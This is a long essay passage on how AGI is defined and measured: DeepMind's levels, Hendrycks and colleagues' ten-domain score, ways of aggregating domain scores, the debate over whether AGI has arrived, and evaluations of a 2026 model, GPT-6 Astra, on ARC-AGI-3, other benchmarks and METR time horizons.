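Another participant predicted that a Gato-like model would still be slow and expensive after two years, and that controlling robots in real time would remain difficult. Four years later, this holds for the strongest general models. Playground reports that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a RoboDojo test with real robots, and that each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing.

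## Language models measured on graded definitions of AGI

Even before language models began to rival dedicated robot models, they had made the term "AGI" harder to apply. GPT-4 was too broad to count as narrow AI and too unreliable to match a capable adult. In March 2023, Microsoft researchers who had tested it before its release called their paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a title that put it in neither category. Other researchers replaced the yes-or-no question with scales, so that they can try to measure how far a model has come through the transitional zone between narrow AI and AGI.

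### Levels of AGI

The best-known scale came from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", compared nine earlier definitions and kept what they thought worked. They judge a system by what it can do, however it does it, and a demonstration is enough even if nobody ever puts the system to work. Physical tasks are optional, but a general system must be able to learn new skills. Their grid crosses five levels of performance with two kinds of scope:

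| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
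| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

From level 2 upwards, models are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A model's English writing, for example, is compared with that of literate, fluent English speakers. The chatbots of 2023 reached "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and anything that required factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues therefore classed them as "Emerging AGI".

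To earn a level, a general system has to reach it on most tasks, and the paper leaves "most" undefined. If $N(\tau_\ell)$ is the number of tasks on which the system reaches the standard for level $\ell$, $n$ is the total number of tasks, and $q$ is the required share, then

$$\text{level} = \max\{\ell : N(\tau_\ell)/n \ge q\}$$

Suppose a model is "Expert" at 40% of tasks, "Competent" at another 45% and "Emerging" at the remaining 15%. It reaches "Competent" or better on 85%, so it is a Competent AGI if the required share of tasks, $q$, is 80% and an Emerging AGI if $q$ is 90%. Morris and colleagues expected $q$ to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities also vary across tasks. They declined to propose a list of tasks, so nobody can calculate a model's level from the paper alone.

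The first level is also very wide, ranging from an unskilled person to just short of the median skilled adult on most tasks. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update of the paper still put AI at "Emerging". Models improved enormously in those two years but stayed within the first level.

Gato is hard to place on this grid, and Morris and colleagues don't list it. It conversed worse than an unskilled adult, so it was hardly an Emerging AGI, but "narrow" doesn't fit it either. The grid has no category between narrow and general scope. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* fills this gap with five levels of generality, the fourth of which requires success across most human cognitive task domains.

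Graded definitions also depend on which humans set the standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean "Competent AGI", which it describes as roughly median human-level intelligence. But the median skilled adult is a different person for each task. Probably no one alive reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, so a machine that did would have far broader abilities than any person.

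### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts a number on how far language models are from AGI. More than thirty people wrote it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, who had mocked the claims about Gato. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

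To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving many kinds of test to many people and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from these groups, each worth 10 points, and left out physical abilities. A system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

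| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a dropped glass bottle | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
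| Long-term memory storage | Name someone introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, which the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored could not do, and another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. The total alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from new kinds of input and how much from better thinking.

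GPT-5's most important score is its zero for long-term memory storage. It could use whatever was in its current context, but it didn't reliably store new information for later conversations, whereas a person who learns a colleague's name on Monday normally knows it on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual remedies "capability contortions". An engineer can put a company's entire code into a model's context each time, or let the model search a database, which hides that it learned nothing from last week's work. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

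The scoring is coarse in places. Both models got 0 of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, so if GPT-5 invented fewer than GPT-4, the total doesn't show it. The equal weights are a choice too, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. It is easy to check how much they matter. If long-term memory storage has weight $w$ and the other nine domains share the rest equally, GPT-5's score is

$$(1 - w) \times \frac{57}{90} \times 100$$

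Leaving out memory storage raises the score to 63, and doubling its weight to 20% lowers it to 51. Reasonable changes to this weight therefore move the score by about six points either way.

Aguilera Briones points to other choices that the psychological theory doesn't settle, such as how to adapt human tests to machines and under what conditions to test memory. The memory conditions could matter a lot. If a chatbot saves notes in a file and reads them the next day, one grader might give it points for remembering and another might call the file a contortion. In 2023, Morris and colleagues raised a more basic worry, that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a computer. People with large vocabularies usually have decent memories too, so a few tests reveal a lot about a person. GPT-5's scores show that this inference fails badly for a language model. Testing every domain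 separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, is a sensible response, though each test could still mislead.

Khoja, one of the paper's authors, treated the 57% score as a measure of how close AI is to AGI. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued that AI was already halfway to AGI and that the remaining work was mostly ordinary research and engineering. Khoja later gave even odds of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028. But the points are not equally hard to gain. The remaining 43 could take much longer than the first 57, because the hardest abilities tend to come last, or a single invention that gave models a lasting memory could add ten points at once.

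No scores seem to exist for models later than GPT-5. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still used the October 2025 figures. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with suitable software around it would do better, especially on memory, but would not reach 100% in every domain. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so its score of 57% is out of date as a measure of current models.

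### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, whose authors include Morris and Shane Legg. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, the paper divides cognition into ten parts, which it calls faculties, but the lists differ. Eight of the paper's faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The paper doesn't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware, but recommends measuring it too.

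In their procedure, evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers have never seen and that an outside party has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score.

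The DeepMind team would test a system together with its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. They admit this can spoil a test, since a model that looks up a historical date isn't remembering it. They are more lenient about saved notes than Hendrycks and colleagues, because their definition of memory covers how well a system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism.

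They also hold that a system which lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. This is a stricter standard than it may seem, because few *people* are above the median in everything. Suppose a person's score in faculty $i$ is $G + S_i$, where $G$ is a general ability shared by all ten faculties and $S_i$ is specific to one of them. Suppose also that all eleven quantities are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Any two faculties then have a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median in all ten when every $S_i$ is larger than $-G$. Since $-G$ follows the same bell curve, it has to be the smallest of eleven interchangeable numbers, and the chance of that is

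$$\frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

On these assumptions, a machine just above the median in every faculty would have a profile that ten in eleven adults lack.

The framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* has not yet shown where any real model stands. The paper's three profiles are of invented systems, and it describes existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition as inadequate. When Google announced the paper, it also opened a public contest to build the missing tests, with $200,000 in prizes across five weakly tested faculties, as 吴 (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*.

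### Two models with the same average

Scoring a model in ten domains doesn't settle how to combine the scores. Suppose two hypothetical models, Steady and Forgetful, are scored so that 100 in a domain is the level of a well-educated adult. Steady scores 90 in all ten domains. Forgetful scores 100 in nine and zero in long-term memory storage.

| Rule | Steady | Forgetful |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90 | 90 |
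| Minimum score | 90 | 0 |
| General if all ten domains reach 80 | Yes | No |
| General if at least nine domains reach 100 | No | Yes |

Both models have the same average. Judged by their minimum scores, Steady is close to human level and Forgetful is at the very bottom. A threshold rule can favour either model, depending on how high the threshold is and how many exceptions are allowed. The last rule resembles the "most tasks" criterion of Morris and colleagues. The one above it resembles the scheme in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), where a system must pass a gate in every family of tasks to reach a level, and is judged only on its worst set of tests in each family.

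Most of this disagreement disappears at the top of the scale, because no domain can score above 100. An average of 100 therefore requires 100 in every domain, which makes the minimum 100 too. The average and the minimum differ most in the transitional zone, which is where people want a measurement.

The best rule depends on what the score is for. Forgetful is the better choice for translating a contract, because the document contains everything it needs. It would be a frustrating assistant, because someone would have to explain the job again every day. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about almost exactly this case, a system with a 90% score and no memory storage, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

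Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to settle the matter with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$. The formula gives the ordinary average at $p = 1$ and the geometric mean (the $n$-th root of the product of the scores) at $p = 0$. As $p$ falls, weak domains pull the result down more, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. By Fourati's figures, GPT-5 scores 58% at $p = 1$ (one point above the original total), 50% at $p = 0.5$, 16% at $p = 0$ and 0% at $p = -1$. Averaging over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

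The geometric mean exposes the weak spot that the ordinary average hides, but the 16% is largely an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. Any geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, in effect a millionth of full marks. With a hundredth instead, the same formula gives 39%. No one has measured whether GPT-5's memory is a millionth or a hundredth of a person's.

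Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things, and harder or easier puzzles would have changed the ARC-AGI-2 score without changing the 24%.

### The case that AGI has already arrived

Graded definitions also change the argument about whether AGI already exists. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that it did. They held that generality is what matters and that language models had it, because the models could discuss almost any topic in several languages, perform a wide range of tasks, and pick up a new one from a few examples in the prompt. Morris and colleagues replied that generality has to come with performance, so programming doesn't count toward a model's generality if the code it writes often fails.

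Morris and colleagues place chatbots at "Emerging AGI", the lowest AGI level on the DeepMind grid, and they place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI at the same level. The two sides therefore agree about nearly everything on the grid except whether its lowest level should be called AGI. Whatever that level is called, learning a new task from the prompt is a real advance on Gato.

A stronger version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued that language models have general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another. Johnson, writing for the university, sets out the reasoning:

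1. General intelligence means competence in many domains, with real depth in each.
2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like mind or superhuman ability, because individual people lack some of these and nobody denies that they are intelligent.
3. People infer intelligence in others from what they do, and stronger performances are stronger evidence. The first tier of evidence is ordinary conversation, the second is expert work such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discovery.
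4. The best language models have reached the first two tiers, and few people ever reach the third.
5. They are therefore generally intelligent.

For the first tier, they could point to an experiment at their own university in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. They answer the complaint that models make things up by saying that people have false memories and biases. When critics object that models have no body, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move and communicated through synthesised speech.

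In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus first object that the San Diego group has changed the meaning of "AGI", which used to stand for flexible competence in new situations. Earlier usage partly supports them. In the 2000s book that popularised the term, AGI meant systems that could learn to solve problems unknown to their makers. But Gubrud's earlier definition also depended on whether a machine could take over a person's work, so the term never had one settled meaning.

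They also distrust the evidence. Companies train models on material close to the tests, and chatbots with little ability have fooled judges in Turing tests before. This is a good argument against relying on any published test, but it has less force against problems that nobody had solved. In early 2026 Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's mathematical discoveries as recombinations of known techniques, some on problems that had stayed open only because few people had tried them. Obscurity can't explain a later example, the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which is one of the most famous in mathematics. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI has since disclosed a proposed solution. OpenAI reports that an internal model generated the proposed proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it.

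Their deeper objection is that the same behaviour can come from different processes. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people, and the birds succeeded even on new photographs, but few would credit them with abstract thought. More recently, an experiment found that language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise traces the San Diego claim to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does.

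One can reply that the news experiment found the difference by observing behaviour. A test that rewards people for admitting uncertainty would have detected it, so the result is a reason to improve tests and doesn't show that tests can't work. An internal difference that never affected what a system could do would matter to a philosopher of mind but not to someone forecasting AI capabilities.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object on economic grounds, citing estimates that AI could reliably do only a small part of most jobs and would add at most 0.66% to productivity over ten years. The San Diego authors answer that profit and efficiency can result from intelligence but are not part of its definition. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, noting that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. The estimates also date from 2023 to 2025, so they describe much weaker systems than today's.

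Todd writes that in early 2026, models were worse than almost anyone at running a project lasting more than a couple of days, or at learning from experience over more than about a week. Supporters answered that the models had the raw intelligence and needed only the right software around them. Todd thinks some of the gaps were in the models themselves, and adds that even if the right software could close the gaps, AGI would not exist until someone had built that software.

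Memory is the hardest case for the San Diego argument. People share many of the faults excused in that argument, but healthy adults remember yesterday. A patient with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories and still reason and converse well, and it would be strange to say that the patient was no longer generally intelligent. This comparison supports counting a system with the same deficit as intelligent, but it doesn't show that the system can do what a person does in a job, because the patient can't do that either.

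Much of the dispute is therefore about whom to compare the model with. The San Diego group compares it with an individual, who is ignorant of most subjects. Todd compares it with specialists, since employers hire people who are good at the particular job. He argues that a machine able to replace specialists almost everywhere could transform the economy and speed up research. That is a good reason to watch for such a machine, but it doesn't show that a less capable one lacks general intelligence.

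### A drive to the Bay Area

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the quarrel over AGI to a drive to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. It has no sharp boundary, and disagreement about such a vague destination grows as one gets closer to it. A driver leaving New York has about 2,900 miles to go. San Francisco and San Jose are roughly 50 miles apart, so it hardly matters which of them counts as arriving. If $g$ is the gap between two possible destinations and $r$ the distance left, the disagreement relative to the rest of the trip is

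$$\frac{g}{r}$$

The gap is under 2% of the remaining distance in New York and 50% at a hundred miles out. Its size stays the same, but it becomes a larger share of the distance left, until one passenger says they have arrived and another says they haven't.

The comparison explains why people can disagree more about AGI as AI improves, even if no one is confused and the word has a meaning. It also suggests that it was easy to agree in 2010 that AGI didn't exist because no system met any of the definitions.

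Disagreement over whether current models count as AGI doesn't show that AGI is near. It would be evidence of that only if it were more likely when AGI is close than when it is far away, and people were already disagreeing in 2022, when Daniel Kokotajlo called Gato a "sub-human-level AGI". Companies also have reasons to announce AGI early. 吴 describes "AGI" as a story that helps to attract customers and capital, and that incentive would produce disagreement however far away AGI is.

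The analogy to a drive between San Jose and San Francisco is also weak because nobody knows how far a fluent, knowledgeable chatbot is from a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The second might follow the first by a few years or by decades. A single position also can't describe a model's progress as it can a car's, since GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and none in storing memories.

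## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to this model. A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Both men had a stake in the claim, since Nvidia sells OpenAI the chips it trains its models on.

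Neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it, as the AGI Society pointed out that month. Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it "hasn't played out like that at all".

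Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI a poorly defined and "irrelevant marketing term". The newsletter Latent Space made a narrower claim, that OpenAI had trained a model able to automate much of its own AI engineering. This claim is easier to check because a laboratory can give the model such work and see whether it gets done.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures would only count against the claim that Astra matches *every* human ability. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions. If AGI means "generally smarter than humans", she asked, which humans, at what, and with what tools? She concluded that Astra had not achieved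 AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by, though strictly that is a reason to make no claim either way.

### When the word had legal force

A year earlier, a remark like Brockman's could have had legal consequences. AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights under its contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI had an incentive to declare it early, while Microsoft had an incentive to dispute it for as long as possible. Because the term was vague, the companies tried both setting a measurable threshold for AGI and having a referee decide whether it had been reached.

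The $100 billion profit figure was the measurement. Accountants can check it, but a narrow system could have met it, and a brilliant one would have failed it by losing money. The independent panel of October 2025 was the referee. To rule on Astra, its members would have had to settle the question that Walsh, Johnson and Brockman were arguing about, with a great deal of money depending on the answer.

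The terms of April 2026 removed the problem by making the companies' arrangements independent of technical progress. Brockman's interviewer noted that the definition of AGI was finally out of the Microsoft agreement. When Brockman spoke of an AGI era five months later, his statement had no effect under that agreement.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The best single piece of evidence for Astra's generality is its result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that Brockman described on social media as "now saturated". The ARC Prize Foundation runs it and follows François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In rough form, for a given level of skill,

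$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \frac{\text{difficulty of the generalisation}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

By this standard, a system that masters an unfamiliar game in ten minutes is more intelligent than one that needs ten thousand hours to reach the same level. The foundation therefore defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

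The first two versions of the benchmark used static puzzles. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each task in the second version was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. Astra scores 98.5% on the first version and 95% on the second.

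ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn the controls and rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. To set a human standard, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. This is somewhat stricter than a typical person's performance because it leaves out the people who gave up.

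ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It now reports that people are still more efficient than brute-force approaches, but that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has learned a game's rules. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it had invented for each game, recording where objects were, what each control moved, and the order in which to use the controls.

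The improvement was also very fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

Counting actions measures only the experience a player gains inside the game, whereas Chollet's definition also counts everything Astra learned in training. OpenAI has disclosed little about that training beyond its scale, on more than 100,000 chips, so nobody outside the company can tell how unfamiliar these games were to the model. The training doesn't explain the result away, because GPT-5.5 also had an enormous training run and could hardly play at all. Still, "as efficiently as a human" holds only for the number of actions, since Astra's efficiency relative to all its experience hasn't been measured.

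It is false when measured by cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, while the foundation paid its human players under $18 for each game they attempted and completed. At that rate, $18,817 would pay people to play more than a thousand games, far more than the benchmark contains.

ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning in September. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and "any skill a human can" covers far more than small puzzles on a screen.

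### Should the model or the whole system be judged?

Astra has two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, and the difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries information from one request to the next. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize tested both at six settings of reasoning effort:

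| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, effort made almost no difference, and Astra at its laziest setting easily beat Astra at full effort without it. Keeping hold of earlier thoughts evidently mattered more than thinking harder at each step. (The comparison with the median player comes from the run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, and not from the 99.9% run.)

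The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes what its title suggests. That is half right. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of the same two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the new model, lists Sol at 7.8%. If the tripling applies to that score, the four combinations look like this:

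| | Without the two features | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Compared with Sol alone, adding the harness raises the score by about 16 points, switching to Astra raises it by 55, and doing both raises it by 92. Most of the gain therefore needed the new model, and the harness helped Astra more than it helped Sol. The harness was not enough to reach 99.9% by itself, since it did not get Sol to that score in July.

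Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. A human player doesn't forget her reasoning after every move, so the standard harness imposes a handicap that no person faces, but ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it by working out what to write down. The standard harness is also the only one that lets a buyer compare companies on equal terms. For forecasting, it seems better to judge the whole system, since forecasters need to know what somebody can build and run, and preserved reasoning is a standard feature that anyone using OpenAI's models can switch on.

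The same allowance is harder to defend as more is added to the model. In another test, the foundation let Astra run code, and the model wrote a maze solver, a combat planner and a program that predicted the patrols. The human players had no tools, not even a notepad. Those results reflect the model and its tools together, and the foundation labels them that way.

Brockman's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that goes on learning, whereas present systems mostly write things down. Brockman called that a detail. He said that if a system adapts to its user, it makes no difference whether the memory is in the network's weights or in a scratchpad, and that scratchpads had gone "unreasonably far". Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 a zero for storing memories, would call the scratchpad a contortion. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the disagreement, because it requires a model to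 remember a game only until the game ends and doesn't test whether playing today would help the model play better next week.

### Strong and weak results

Away from games, Astra's results are very uneven. OpenAI's own figures include the following, with the highest score it lists for any of Anthropic's Claude models:

| Test | Subject | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attacks on known software flaws | 100% | 78.5% | 70% |
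| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

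These percentages are not on a common scale, so they don't show that the model is superhuman at mathematics and less than half competent at office work. The announcement gives no human score for AutomationBench, where 41.4% would be poor if an ordinary employee scored 95% and excellent if she scored 30%. Most professional mathematicians would presumably do badly on FrontierMath's hardest tier. ARC-AGI-3 is unusual in having a human baseline for every level, which is a large part of why people took its result seriously.

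The comparison with earlier models is more informative. Astra's weakest result in the table, on AutomationBench, is also one of its largest improvements, at more than double Sol's score. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ranks Astra first on a multi-test index from the research organisation Epoch AI, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Fable led by 167 to 164. With scores this close, if Astra was AGI in September, it is hard to see why Fable wasn't, yet Brockman and Huang singled out Astra.

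Astra has also worked on mathematical problems whose answers weren't already known. Mathematicians had long been able to prove only that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered this bound to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. The Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence about Astra, because a stronger internal model found the proof before Astra formalised and checked it. The AGI Society sensibly treats what several of a company's systems can do together as evidence about the company, not as evidence that Astra can do all of it.

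### Older tests and a list of ten tasks

The claim that Astra is AGI came without a test, so the AGI Society reasonably compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The list begins with Turing's imitation game. In the Lovelace test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Other tests require a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earn a university degree as a student would, or do the jobs that people are paid for.

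Many of these tests have no result for Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the comparison uses evidence from earlier GPT models. The kitchen test requires a body, so Astra could attempt it only by controlling a robot. The jobs test, proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, is closest to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but no single benchmark score can show that a model has passed it.

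Gary Marcus responded to Huang's announcement with a more recent list, ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and converting mathematicians' proofs into a form a computer can check. Three are much harder: writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel.

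Those three make the threshold of eight stricter than it sounds, because a system that managed everything else would stop at seven. Suppose it is certain of the other seven and has an independent chance $p$ at each of the prize-level tasks. Its chance of reaching eight is

$$1 - (1 - p)^3$$

If $p$ is 20%, the result is 49%. The verdict would then depend on whether a machine can do, at least once, something very few people ever do. This is an odd condition for general intelligence, though a fair one for a bet between an optimist and a sceptic.

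Some of Astra's results are relevant to the list. Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof is the kind of work the proof-checking task requires, though that task covers arbitrary proofs, not just one famous proof. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, but its abstract, turn-based games are much simpler than most commercial games. On this evidence, there was a good case in September that Astra could do some of the ten tasks, but it had not been shown to do eight.

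### A week of work, at what reliability?

Another way to put a machine's ability in human terms is the time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is the main source of these figures. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff pay skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then run each model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes. If $t$ is the time a task takes a person, one can write such a curve as

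$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, since the chance of success is one half when $t = h$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At the 80% horizon, $(t/h)^\beta = 1/4$, so $t = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.86, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or a week of work, has an 80% horizon of only about 8 hours, or a day of work, and 80% reliability would still be low for an employee.

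The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

By May 2026 METR's tests had become too easy for the best models, and METR began to warn that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported evaluations relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the technology publication The Information for the main finding, that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the task length they can handle doubles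 every 3.6 months.

If the working-week horizon is for a 50% success rate, it is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon from 13 months earlier, or about four doublings. That is in line with the trend or slightly ahead of it. Astra therefore looks like an impressive continuation of rapid progress rather than the start of a new era.

The exact time horizons are less reliable than the trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that increasing the horizon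 by the same multiple is not always equally hard. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was far easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Even a perfectly measured horizon would not show that a model can do a job, for reasons METR itself gives. Its tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether they were completed. The human times come from people new to the problem, who are slower than an employee who knows the code. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that nobody has fully specified.

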